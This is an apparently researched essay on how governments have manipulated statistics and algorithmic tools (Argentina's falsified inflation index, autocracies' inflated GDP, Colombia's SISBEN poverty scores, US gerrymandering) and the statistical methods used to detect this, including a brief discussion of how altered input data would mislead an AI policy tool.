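Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007, nine months before a presidential election, the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. MercoPress (2012) reports that Guillermo Moreno, the official behind the takeover, had pressed the statistician in charge, Graciela Bevacqua, to leave off the decimals. Dropping the decimals from a monthly inflation rate of 1.9% would make it 1%, which would lower the yearly rate from 25% to 13%.

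During 2007, official inflation stayed below 10%, while surveys found that people expected up to 30%. Economists began pricing small baskets of goods themselves and got much higher figures than INDEC. The government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative, and this objection had some merit.

Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, found a way to answer it. From October 2007, as Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, explains, software visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day and recorded the price of everything on sale. For each category $j$, such as milk, Cavallo calculated the average daily price change as

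$$R^j_t = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the price of product $i$ on day $t$ and $n$ is the number of products in the category. This is a geometric average. If one of two cartons of milk goes up by 4% and the other stays the same, milk goes up by about 2%. Multiplying the daily changes together gives an index for each category, and weighting the categories as INDEC did gives the overall index.

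To test whether supermarket websites are a good guide to inflation, Cavallo applied the method in four other Latin American countries. Average annual inflation between late 2007 and early 2011 was 3.0% online and 3.2% officially in Chile, and 27.4% online and 29.4% officially in Venezuela. The two rates were also close in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, the online rate was 20.1% and the official rate was 8.4%. Over the whole period, Argentina's online prices more than doubled, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose by 35%.

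This evidence is so strong because Cavallo also checked the benchmark where nobody suspected the official figures. A gap in Argentina alone could have come from some quirk of online prices, but only if the supermarket's online shoppers had ended up paying over 60% more than people in its shops. Prices at a second, quite different supermarket also showed much higher inflation than INDEC's figures, as did an index of only those goods under government price controls, whose prices jumped when the controls ended. Cavallo then rebuilt the official basket of basic foods, item by item, and found that its price had risen by 91% by March 2011, compared with 31% in INDEC's figures.

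The official index rose and fell at the same times as the online one, but by much less. Cavallo found that an index using one-third of each day's online inflation came remarkably close to the official series. This suggests that a handful of people may have scaled down the final number, which would be easier than having a large staff falsify thousands of prices. This explanation is inferred from the shape of the series. The conclusion that the official number was false does not depend on the exact fraction.

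Other government figures and decisions were also hard to reconcile with the official consumer price index. The GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices that few voters follow, had moved closely with the index until 2006 and then began to rise faster. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which would have been very generous if INDEC's inflation figures were right but sensible if Cavallo's higher estimates were.

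### Detection without deterrence

In February 2011 the government sent letters to several economists who produced independent inflation estimates, imposing large fines and threatening them with jail if they kept publishing. Most complied. Seven provinces, which depend on money from the national government, announced that they would stop publishing their own inflation figures. The online index was harder to suppress because Cavallo's software could collect Argentine prices from abroad. *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017) describes how the website he started had by then grown into the Billion Prices Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a company, PriceStats. In early 2012 PriceStats put annual inflation at 24.4%, and INDEC put it at 9.7%.

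The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013, six years after the takeover. *Argentine inflation data questioned* (2014) reports that the false figures hurt confidence in the government and raised the country's borrowing costs. INDEC launched a new index in early 2014, but economists still doubted it, even though it showed prices rising 3.7% in January alone, about a third of the old index's figure for all of 2013.

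Argentina began repairing its inflation statistics only after voters replaced the government. INDEC stopped publishing the index in December 2015, which left the country with no official measure of inflation, as Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016) explain in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*. They built a series for researchers that uses the official index up to 2007 and online prices afterwards. INDEC published a rebuilt index in mid-2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

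The false figures probably didn't win many votes. Unions, including those of public employees, used private estimates when they negotiated pay, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Citizens not fooled by inflation statistics* describes Argentines as remarkably good at seeing through the official numbers. Low official inflation did reduce the interest the government owed on inflation-linked bonds and helped it avoid sharing tax revenue with the provinces, but Cavallo thinks these gains were too small to matter. More likely, the government wanted to hide what it thought was a temporary rise in inflation in 2007, and then could not correct the figures without admitting it had falsified them. As a result, the index was false all the time, not just before elections.

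Argentina's inflation index is in dispute again in 2026, for a different reason. INDEC still weights prices by an old pattern of household spending, and Javier Milei's government has postponed an updated version. In September the government's spokesman agreed that the method needed updating but ruled out doing so because an election year was close (Ámbito, *INDEC*). Both changing an index just before an election and refusing to change it invite suspicion. Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) links fears for the institute's independence to the postponement, the departure of INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, and the president's attacks on official activity data.

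The gap is much smaller this time. According to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*, a private estimate puts inflation since December 2023 at 344% with the new weights, 15.5 points more than with the old. Because prices have risen more than fourfold, the price level differs by less than 4%. The use of the old weights is also public knowledge. The city of Buenos Aires publishes its own index, and Jueguen (2026) noted in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%* that national inflation in July was well below the city's. Anyone can compare the two indexes, but a gap in one month proves little because residents of the capital spend their money differently.

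### Checking growth from space

There is no supermarket website for the size of an economy. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images instead. Places usually get brighter at night as they get richer, and statistics offices don't control the satellites. In simplified form, Martinez estimated

$$\ln(\text{GDP}) = \mu_i + \delta_t + \phi_0 \ln(L) + \phi_1\, A \ln(L) + \dots$$

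where $L$ is the brightness of a country's lights, $A$ is how authoritarian its government is, and $\mu_i$ and $\delta_t$ allow for permanent differences between countries and for changes common to all of them in a year. If every government reported honestly, and light tracked output equally well everywhere, $\phi_1$ would be zero. It was positive, meaning that the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that 2% becomes 2.7%.

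Output and light could be related differently in autocracies without any manipulation. An oil exporter or a country still connecting villages to the grid will not brighten in the same way as a rich democracy. An earlier version of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) tested for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the capacity of statistics offices, and they did not explain the gap. The gap was also wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. The aid pattern is hard to explain by electrification, but it makes sense if governments stop wanting to look poor.

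In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that the exaggeration is in public investment and government consumption, not in international trade, where other countries can check the numbers. A government trying to avoid detection would exaggerate in the same places. But real spending on weapons or office staff also adds to GDP without adding much night-time light, so the pattern may partly reflect what autocracies spend money on.

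The satellite data has faults too, since older images are unreliable for comparisons over time and for thinly populated rural areas. These errors would make autocracies look worse than democracies only if they were larger in the kind of country autocrats tend to run. The 35% is an average across many governments, so it can't show that any one of them lied. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that observers could apply a "satellite correction" to official figures and so push governments to report better, but a correction based on the average would penalise honest autocracies along with dishonest ones.

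### What happens when an AI tool uses the altered figures

A false inflation figure spreads into other statistics, because statisticians use prices to calculate both poverty and real growth. Cavallo worked out what Argentina's figures for early 2011 would have been with online prices:

| | Official | With online prices |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| People in poverty | 9.9% | 25.9% |
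| Annual growth in real GDP | 10% | 0.5% |

The growth figure is rough, since supermarket prices stand in for all prices in the economy.

Suppose a ministry had asked an AI system that year whether to raise benefits for poor families. Given the official column, which showed a booming economy with one person in ten poor, the system could reasonably have advised waiting. The other column showed a stagnant economy with one person in four poor, and using those figures would have changed the advice without any change to the system's objective, weights or instructions.

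An audit of the model alone would miss this kind of tuning, which happens entirely in the input data. The system would pass a paired test that changed the election date or the minister's name, because it would give the same misguided answer to both versions. An auditor could read the whole system prompt and find nothing worse than an instruction to rely on official statistics, which sounds like good practice.

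A language model might do better than a spreadsheet at alerting the ministry to problems with the index. If the model's training data included news reports about INDEC, its output could include a warning that economists disputed the figures. But the data would probably contain less evidence of the dispute after a government had threatened those economists with jail, and an instruction to use only official sources could suppress the warning.

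The more reliable check is to run the tool twice, once with the official series and once with the best outside estimate, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the ministry should have to defend its choice of data; otherwise, the dispute over the figures hardly matters for that decision. Martinez's results suggest starting with the inputs that no third party can verify, since a government can misreport those with the least risk of being caught. But auditors are also least likely to find outside estimates for these inputs.

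Small biases in forecasts can pass through a tool in the same way. In a country where taxes take 40% of GDP, overestimating growth by 0.3 points adds about 0.12% of GDP to expected revenue. This is roughly a quarter of the average pre-election rise in spending that de Haan and colleagues found across countries. A budget tool that took the finance ministry's forecast as given would do its arithmetic correctly and still report that the government could afford this much extra spending.

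## Colombia's poverty score and local elections

Colombia's poverty score is the closest precedent for incumbents manipulating an algorithmic policy tool, because a computer program determined who could get help and the people who entered its data worked for politicians. A few officials can lower an inflation index because it is a single number, but each family has its own poverty score. Changing scores to win votes therefore requires access to families' records, which Colombia's elected mayors had.

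### How the score worked

Colombia's spending on social programmes doubled between 1992 and 1996. In 1994 the government introduced SISBEN, a system for selecting beneficiaries, to direct the money to the poor. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families that scored 47 or less could usually get subsidised health insurance. The first survey ran until 2003 and covered about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of the population.

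The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover investigated this survey in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). The formula, which they print in a web appendix, gives each answer a number of points and adds them up. This is how it would score an invented family:

| Part of the score | Highest possible | Invented family |
|---|---|---|
| Education and social security | 30.59 | 9.09 |
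| Housing and appliances | 24.44 | 17.35 |
| Household make-up, crowding and income | 27.61 | 7.00 |
| Water, toilet and rubbish collection | 17.36 | 17.36 |
| Total | 100.00 | 50.80 |

The family scores slightly too high for the insurance. Its toilet is connected to the sewer, which adds 6.83 points, while a latrine would add 2.45. If someone changes that one answer to "latrine", the score falls to 46.4 and the family qualifies.

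The national planning department (DNP) wrote the questionnaire and supplied the program. Municipalities decided when to hold interviews, carried them out and processed the answers. Each also kept its own database, and nobody combined these into a national one, according to the *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from CONPES, the government's economic and social council. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another post later.

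### From extra interviews to lower scores

Between 1994 and 1997, municipalities held unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, especially the one in 1997. Many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, so a visit from an interviewer looked like a favour from the mayor. Camacho and Conover's 2010 working paper calls this timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt, and every interview could have been honest.

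Some time after July 1997, the DNP explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. People were also starting to realise that they needed a low score as well as an interview. The bursts of interviews around elections stopped, and from 1998 scores began to cluster just below 47.

Camacho and Conover explain the switch with a model in which the incumbent chooses between the two methods. In simplified form, the best choices are

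$$p = \frac{K(1-F)}{c} \qquad\qquad n = \frac{KF}{\eta}$$

Here $p$ is the share of families above the cutoff whose scores the incumbent lowers, and $n$ is the share of interviews held before the election. $F$ is the share of families whose true scores fall below the cutoff. $K$ is larger when winning is worth more, when voters value the benefit more and when the race is closer. $c$ is the cost of cheating, and $\eta$ is the cost of holding extra interviews.

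Once officials had the formula, they no longer had to guess which answers to change. That lowered $c$, so the model predicts more cheating. It also predicts less cheating in poorer towns, where fewer families need a lower score.

### The density test

Suppose that two towns each interview 1,000 families. This small histogram, written as a table, shows how many families get each score near the cutoff, with scores rounded up to a whole number:

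| Score | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 40 | 41 | 42 | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| Town B | 52 | 58 | 67 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

In Town A, the number of families barely changes from one score to the next. Unmanipulated scores should look like this, because families' real circumstances don't change abruptly at 47. In Town B, the number drops from 67 to 20 exactly where eligibility ends. Both towns have 251 families in this range, so it looks as though someone in Town B moved 54 families from just above the cutoff to just below it.

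A density test measures this drop by fitting one smooth line to the counts below the cutoff and another to the counts above it, then estimating the gap between them at the cutoff. A gap much larger than its margin of error is unlikely to be due to chance.

Camacho and Conover found no significant gap in any year from 1994 to 1997. They estimated the gap at 0.02 in 1997, 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001, apparently in percentage points of each year's interviews.

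To compare municipalities, they used a cruder measure. They took the share of families within three points below the cutoff, subtracted the share within three points above it, and divided the difference by three. This gives −0.002 for Town A and 0.034 for Town B. The real average in the six months before an election was 0.033. This measure can mislead, because in some towns the number of families falls steeply around a score of 47 for reasons other than manipulation. Comparing a town with itself at other times is therefore safer.

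A density test cannot identify who changed the scores. It also misses false scores far from the cutoff, so investigators need to look at the underlying answers too.

### Traces in the records

Camacho and Conover searched for families whose scores on all four parts of the formula exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the municipalities and months where such matches were most common, which identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a 1993 national household survey. And 91% were interviewed after 1997, although those years made up only about 60% of the survey period.

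In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews recorded on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Thousands of families are unlikely to have arranged this by themselves. A density test at 47 would have missed these records because their scores were all well below that point.

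Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, and their distribution dropped just as sharply at the cutoff. So whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers rather than the final scores.

Some municipalities were less careful. Four recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all below the cutoff. A score of exactly zero is highly unlikely, yet 14,354 families received one, most of them in eight other municipalities.

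A more ambiguous error appeared in 720 municipalities. Clerks had to type the year's minimum wage into the program, which used it to rate each family's income. A single entry that was too high would make every family in the town look poorer. The discrepancies are consistent with wrong entries, but the records can't show whether the clerks made them on purpose.

National household surveys provided an outside benchmark because mayors did not control them. Camacho and Conover used the formula to score families in surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, and found no drop at 47 in any of them. The 1993 survey is an especially good comparison because the DNP used it to pilot SISBEN, with almost identical questions, before answers could affect anyone's benefits.

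They estimated from the difference between the two sets of scores that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, which they call a back-of-the-envelope figure. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

### The link to close elections

None of this shows that the purpose was to win votes. To test that, Camacho and Conover checked whether scores piled up more where the mayor's party had more to gain from a few extra votes. They measured how close an election was as

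$$\text{competition} = 1 - \frac{\text{winner's votes} - \text{runner-up's votes}}{\text{total votes}}$$

so a tie scores 1. They used the result of the previous election, because cheating could have affected the margin in the current one.

When the previous race had been about 18 percentage points closer, the pile-up in the six months before the next election was about 0.005 larger on the cruder measure, or roughly 15% of the average. Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself over time, so permanent differences between municipalities can't explain the result. They repeated the test on the preceding six months and on the same months a year earlier. Closer races did not go with larger pile-ups in either period.

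This is good evidence of an electoral motive, because families would want insurance just as much in a year without an election. It is not overwhelming, because the main estimate uses only 132 observations, while the checks on other months use more than 450 each and so cover a different mix of towns.

The evidence that outside scrutiny restrained the cheating is weaker. Municipalities with more newspaper readers or more community organisations had slightly smaller pile-ups and held slightly fewer of their interviews before elections. In the web appendix, a standard-deviation increase in either kind of scrutiny is associated with a reduction of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations in the pile-up. These comparisons are between different towns, and a town with many newspaper readers probably has other advantages, such as better-trained staff. The newspaper figures also date from 2004, after the survey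 had ended.

### Other explanations for the pile-up

The formula itself does not seem to explain the unusual number of scores just below 47. Camacho and Conover counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found no drop at the cutoff. Their count unrealistically treats every combination as equally likely, but household surveys of real families show no drop either.

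Colombia also had a recession in 1999, when the economy shrank by 4.2%. A recession would lower scores generally, but it would not explain a sharp break at exactly 47. The pile-up had already appeared in 1998, and it was missing from the 2003 household survey.

The evidence gives little support to another possible explanation, that officials got better at finding poor families. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant, apart from bursts around elections. Municipalities that held interviews later were not significantly poorer than those that held them earlier. In one town with a large pile-up, neighbourhoods visited after 1998 had looked no worse off in the 1993 census than those visited before.

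It is harder to rule out that families lied or that interviewers helped them. People reportedly hid possessions, and even borrowed children, before an interview. Camacho and Conover point out that interviewers could see the house and that families had to show identity documents. They also argue that lying would not explain why the pile-up began just after officials learned the formula.

That last argument is not conclusive, because officials could have passed the formula to families, and interviewers could have sold them the right answers. The near-identical records are the best evidence of changes made centrally, but they cover at most about a seventh of the estimated three million people. For the rest, the case against politicians depends mainly on the timing and the link to close elections.

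The manipulation may not always have harmed the public, since lowering scores could have helped families in need whom the formula wrongly excluded. Camacho and Conover raise this possibility, but think the benefits were probably wasted if families got them through political connections.

Suspicions were public long before this research. In October 2000, the newspaper El País reported in a headline that politicians were offering SISBEN interviews in exchange for votes. Miller (2013) cites reports of manipulation from 2000 to 2003, including two by the DNP. The government therefore knew about the problem while the first survey was still running, and responded by redesigning the system.

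### Whether to publish the formula

The DNP had a fair reason to explain the formula in 1997, since officials running a welfare system ought to understand it. But those officials also controlled the answers used to calculate the score, so they could learn from the explanation which ones to change.

Keeping the formula secret would have made the cheating harder to prove, because Camacho and Conover needed the formula to recompute the scores, spot the impossible ones and score the household surveys. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking whether the formula itself favours a particular region or group. Publishing an AI system's system prompt poses the same dilemma.

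Outsiders can run the density test with only the scores and the cutoff, and can search for duplicate records with only the answers or the scores for each part. A government could therefore keep the formula secret and still release anonymised records for these checks. Camacho and Conover's own replication data are public. The government could also publish each formula after retiring it. Outsiders can still check old scores with the first SISBEN formula, which nobody can now use to get benefits. But this kind of check may come years after the election.

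### Later versions of SISBEN

Between 2002 and 2005, Colombia introduced SISBEN II, which had different questions and a formula that the government kept secret. The DNP combined the municipal records in one national database. The government also set guidelines that limited interviews and new benefits before elections in some municipalities.

*Notas de Política*, a 2010 policy bulletin from the Universidad de los Andes, judged the second version harder to manipulate than the first. But the second version had replaced family income with the official grade of the neighbourhood, which counted for more than any other input. The national database soon showed people asking for a lower grade to reduce their scores. They could guess that a poorer neighbourhood would help without knowing the formula.

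SISBEN III came into use in 2011 without the neighbourhood grade, and each social programme now set its own cutoff. Again, people found ways to lower their scores. Between 2011 and 2015, the number of people scoring below 30, low enough to qualify for nearly every national programme, grew by 13% a year, while the whole database grew by 4.4%. One type of dwelling made up no more than 7% of homes in a household survey but 24% to 43% in SISBEN, depending on the area. In an example from CONPES's document, a family that had lived in a house reported living in a single room, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1 with nothing else changed.

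Municipalities could calculate a provisional score before the DNP published the official one. By changing an answer and recalculating, staff and residents could learn what lowered a score without seeing the formula. Keeping a formula secret does little to protect it if people can test it as often as they like.

CONPES mostly blamed households for this and did not test for a link with elections. Some of the low scores were also out of date, because 74% of the people in the database had not updated their information since 2011 or earlier. Many feared losing their benefits if they reported a better job or a new appliance.

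*Notas de Política* recommends renewing the formula regularly to give people less time to learn how to distort it. The law requires a review every three years, but SISBEN III was still in use five years after its launch. Camacho and Conover also called for heavier penalties. CONPES found in 2016 that the rules still did not specify which offences people committed by manipulating the data, or how the courts could punish them.

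The current version, SISBEN IV, estimates how much a family can earn as well as its living conditions. It replaces the score with four groups, from A to D. The DNP's slides (DNP, 2020) describe interviewers scanning identity cards, recording each home's location and entering answers on mobile devices instead of paper. Municipalities now send changes to a central database daily.

According to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez 2020), a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, the DNP refused a request for details of the formula, saying that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information. Fundación Karisma (2025) reported that the formula was still confidential.

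As well as relying on secrecy, the DNP compares what families say with other records, such as those on deaths, pensions, education and tax. An early comparison flagged 653,000 records. A 2017 decree lists nine reasons for marking a record "under verification", including unexplained changes, income above a limit set by the DNP, and a move without a new interview. The ninth reason is any other inconsistency the DNP identifies.

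The DNP then informs the municipality, which notifies the person and either removes the record or asks for a new interview. In *Resolución 001 de 2025* (2025), the Alcaldía de Barranquilla applies these rules and warns that households must update their details or face exclusion. El Cronista's *Es oficial millones de colombianos corren riesgo de ser eliminados del Sisbén* reports that about 34 million people are registered and that the DNP will remove those whose records stay blocked for three months or more.

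These checks make it much harder for a mayor's staff to invent thousands of poor families. They are less useful against a mayor who acts quickly on flagged records in one neighbourhood and slowly in another. Lopez also objects that the system searches for liars more than for poor people, and that families cannot understand or properly challenge their classification.

The redesign also moved control from mayors to the DNP, which reports to the president's office. Mayors can no longer look up the formula in a pamphlet, but a national government could change the secret formula before a presidential election. Outsiders would struggle to notice. There is no evidence that any government has done this.

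In July 2026, Bogotá began moving from SISBEN to a new income register that combines data from 47 public bodies (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*). Using these records should give interviewers and mayors fewer answers to alter. The register may work less well for informal workers, who make up nearly half of the workforce and whose earnings often don't appear in official records.

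By September, after thousands of complaints (Rios, 2026, *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?*), the DNP was preparing a decree to delay the register until 2027 and correct distortions in how it classified households (Erazo Velasquez, 2026, *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén*). In October, *RUI* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) still said the transition would finish at the end of that month.

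## Computer-drawn electoral districts

American politicians who draw electoral districts can tilt an election without breaking any written rule, because a huge number of maps satisfy the law and they can pick the one they like best. They can do this with accurate data, whereas tilting Colombia's poverty score required somebody to enter false answers. District maps are the best-documented case of software that helps a party stay in power, partly because other people have used much the same software to expose the practice.

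Each US state elects its members of the House of Representatives from districts, one member per district. States normally redraw the districts after the census every ten years, and in many states the legislature draws them. A map drawn for party advantage is called a gerrymander, after Elbridge Gerry, the Massachusetts governor who in 1812 approved a map with a district shaped like a salamander.

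### How a map turns votes into seats

Suppose a state has 500 voters, half for party A and half for party B, and party A divides them into five districts of 100:

| District | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 18 |
| Party B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 82 |

Party A wins four of the five seats with half the vote. It has "packed" many of B's supporters into district 5, where most of their votes are more than B needs to win, and "cracked" the rest across the other four districts, where they lose.

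A real map-drawer works with precincts, the small areas for which officials report votes, and with software that counts the seats a party would win under any map $M$:

$$S(M) = \sum_d \mathbf{1}\left[v_d(M) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here $v_d$ is the party's share of the vote in district $d$, and the bracket is 1 if that share is over half and 0 if not. A program with $S$ as its objective function can move precincts between neighbouring districts and keep the legal changes that add seats. It can also generate thousands of legal maps for the map-drawer to choose from.

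When a party wins more seats, it usually wins them by smaller margins. If there are five districts, a party with 54% of the vote could win them all by having 54% support in each, but it would lose them all if a little over 4% of voters in each district changed sides. Americans call a map that backfires like this a dummymander.

### The ensemble method

Strange shapes and lopsided results are both poor evidence of a gerrymander. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025), a study of New Hampshire's districts, describes how North Carolina replaced a sprawling congressional map with a much neater one that had similar partisan effects. In Massachusetts, Republicans get about 35% of the vote but are spread so evenly across the state that ordinary maps give them no seats.

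An investigator needs to know what the maps would have looked like if nobody had been seeking an advantage. An ensemble, which is a large set of alternative maps generated by neutral rules, shows this.

The investigator begins by listing the rules for drawing districts, none of which concerns political parties. Typically, districts must have equal populations, be in one piece, be reasonably compact and avoid splitting counties.

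A computer then generates thousands of maps that obey these rules. Listing every legal map is impossible, so the program repeatedly makes a random change to the current map to get the next one. In a common version, it merges two neighbouring districts, links their precincts into a random branching network with no loops, and cuts a link to split the network into two parts with equal populations. Repeating this many times produces maps that look nothing like the starting one.

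Next, the investigator replays a past election on each map, adding up the real precinct votes in the new districts to see how many seats each party would have won. The last step is to find where the enacted map, $M_0$, falls among the $N$ simulated ones:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of simulated maps with } S(M_i) \geq S(M_0)}{N}$$

If $p$ is close to zero, almost no map drawn under the neutral rules favours the party as much as the real map. The map-drawer used the same seat count $S$.

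### North Carolina's ten seats

In 2016 a federal court made North Carolina redraw two of its 13 congressional districts because the legislature had sorted voters by race. Republicans controlled the legislature and held ten of the seats. The two chairmen of the redistricting committee, David Lewis and Robert Rucho, told a consultant, Thomas Hofeller, to draw a new map that would keep those ten seats Republican. Hofeller used precinct results from seven past elections.

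Lewis said openly that he wanted a map that would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats only because he did not think one with eleven and two was possible. He also said that "electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats". Republicans won ten seats that November with 53% of the vote.

Voters, the state Democratic Party and the campaign group Common Cause sued. Two of their experts built ensembles:

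| Rules used | Simulated maps | Elected as few Democrats as the real map | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's own, without party advantage | 3,000 | None | 77% elected three or four more Democrats |
| More general ones | 24,518 | Under 1% | Over 70% elected two or three more Democrats |

*Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (2018) separately reached the same conclusion. It replayed the votes of 2012 and 2016 on an ensemble of computer-drawn maps and found that both maps the legislature had enacted that decade were extreme outliers, while a map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges was typical. The judges' map was a useful check on the method because it showed, like Cavallo's supermarket prices in Chile and Brazil, that the benchmark did not indicate manipulation where nobody suspected it.

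### Objections to ensembles

Computer-drawn maps depend on the rules used to generate them. When the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Rucho v. Common Cause*, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that different criteria would produce a different middle map, so a gerrymander could be lawful or not depending on what its makers said they were trying to do. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that using the state's own rules keeps judges from imposing their own idea of a fair result. Her reply works well for North Carolina, where two sets of rules led to the same finding, but less well when a legislature chooses its rules for their partisan effect. For example, a rule to keep cities whole sounds neutral, but in many states it packs Democrats together.

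Analysts also choose which past elections to use, and *Free Elections in the Free State* found that this choice has large effects on the results. In North Carolina, the expert with 3,000 maps avoided this problem by using the same seven elections as Hofeller, so the legislature could hardly call them unrepresentative.

It is also hard to prove that a few thousand maps fairly represent all the legal ones. Random walks can get stuck near where they started, and the merge-and-cut method favours compact districts. If a map were more lopsided than 90% of an ensemble, a slightly different program might find it more lopsided than only 80%. North Carolina's map was more extreme than all 3,000 in its ensemble, so sampling errors are much less likely to change the conclusion, though this does not mean that the odds of drawing such a map by chance were exactly one in 3,000.

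Even a reliable outlier is only circumstantial evidence of a motive. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) says only that an extreme result may indicate that someone drew the map with a goal beyond the stated criteria. That goal could be partisan advantage or the protection of sitting members of both parties. In the North Carolina case, the trial judges considered incumbent protection and the clustering of Democrats in cities as explanations and rejected both. They also had Lewis's own statements as evidence. Kagan expected such admissions to nearly disappear if courts started policing gerrymanders, and future cases would then have to rely on the statistics.

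Tests can also miss a tuned map, and this error gets less attention. A map-drawer can run an ensemble too, and choose a map that is more favourable than 90% of the alternatives but not 99%. That map would pass a test that flags only extreme cases.

### The Supreme Court steps back

A panel of federal judges struck down North Carolina's map twice in 2018, but the state still used it that November. Republicans won nine of the twelve seats that officials could certify, with half the vote. (Fraud had spoiled the thirteenth race.)

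In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. The ruling also covered a Maryland map that Democrats had drawn to take a seat from Republicans. They needed to move about 10,000 people out of one district to equalise populations, but they moved roughly 360,000 voters out and 350,000 in.

Roberts called the maps "highly partisan, by any measure", but objected that judges have no constitutional standard for deciding how much partisanship is too much. Kagan answered that a map worse than all 3,000 alternatives was too partisan by any standard, and that judges decide whether a harm is "substantial" all the time.

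Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve took decades to document. In North Carolina, outsiders had strong evidence while the map was still in use, and the men responsible had explained their aim in public, but no authority was willing to act on the evidence.

Roberts pointed to the states as an alternative. Florida's Supreme Court had struck down a congressional map in 2015 under a state ban on favouring a party, and Pennsylvania's did so in 2018 under a clause requiring "free and equal" elections. Later in 2019 a North Carolina court unanimously threw out the maps for the state legislature. But state courts can reverse course, particularly where voters elect the judges. North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, after Republicans had won a majority on it, that state courts couldn't hear these claims either.

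### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their districts in the middle of the decade to gain five seats. California's Democrats responded with a map meant to gain five seats of their own, and voters approved it that November, replacing the one drawn by the state's independent commission. More Republican states followed, including several in the South after the Supreme Court weakened protections in April 2026 for districts with large minority populations.

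By the midterm elections, nine states had new maps. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) reports that all favoured Republicans except those in California and Utah, and that about one in ten potential voters nationwide had changed districts. The nine included North Carolina and Florida, which drew its new map despite the 2015 ruling against its earlier one.

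Texas was open about its partisan motive, so nobody needed an ensemble to detect it. The 2019 ruling had given states a reason to be open, because federal courts can still strike down a map that sorts voters by race, and a state accused of that can answer that it sorted them by party. A federal court blocked the Texas map as a racial gerrymander in November 2025, but the Supreme Court let the state use it and reversed the decision the following April.

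State courts stopped two other maps, mainly over procedure. Virginia's Supreme Court threw out a voter-approved map that could have given Democrats four more seats. PBS reports that lawmakers had broken the state constitution's rules when they put the proposal on the ballot. Missouri used a new Republican map in its August primary, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that the state could not use it again without voter approval. Federal judges disagreed, and the US Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 25 September, when it ruled in favour of the old map. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court shuts down Missouri redistricting saga in final rebuff to GOP* (2026), the opinion warned that going back to the new map risked "electoral chaos". Missouri's voters rejected the new map in November.

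Whether the redrawing worked depends on what the result is compared with. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated in June that Democrats would have to beat their 2024 presidential margins by 4.9 points to win the House, up from 3.1 points under the old maps. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats. Associated Press' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026) found that Republicans lost most of the seats they had tried to take. Trump would have won over 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the targeted districts, normally a fairly safe margin. But many voters had turned against him, including Latino voters in south Texas whose support the mapmakers had assumed.

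Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, compared the results with what the 2024 maps would have produced and concluded that the new maps won Republicans several extra seats. The old maps are a better benchmark for judging a manipulation than the party's target, since a party can fall far short of its target and still gain. Before the vote, Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that Republicans would do worse without the new maps. In Texas, they won 24 of 38 seats with about 47% of the vote. In North Carolina, however, the new map may have lost them a seat.

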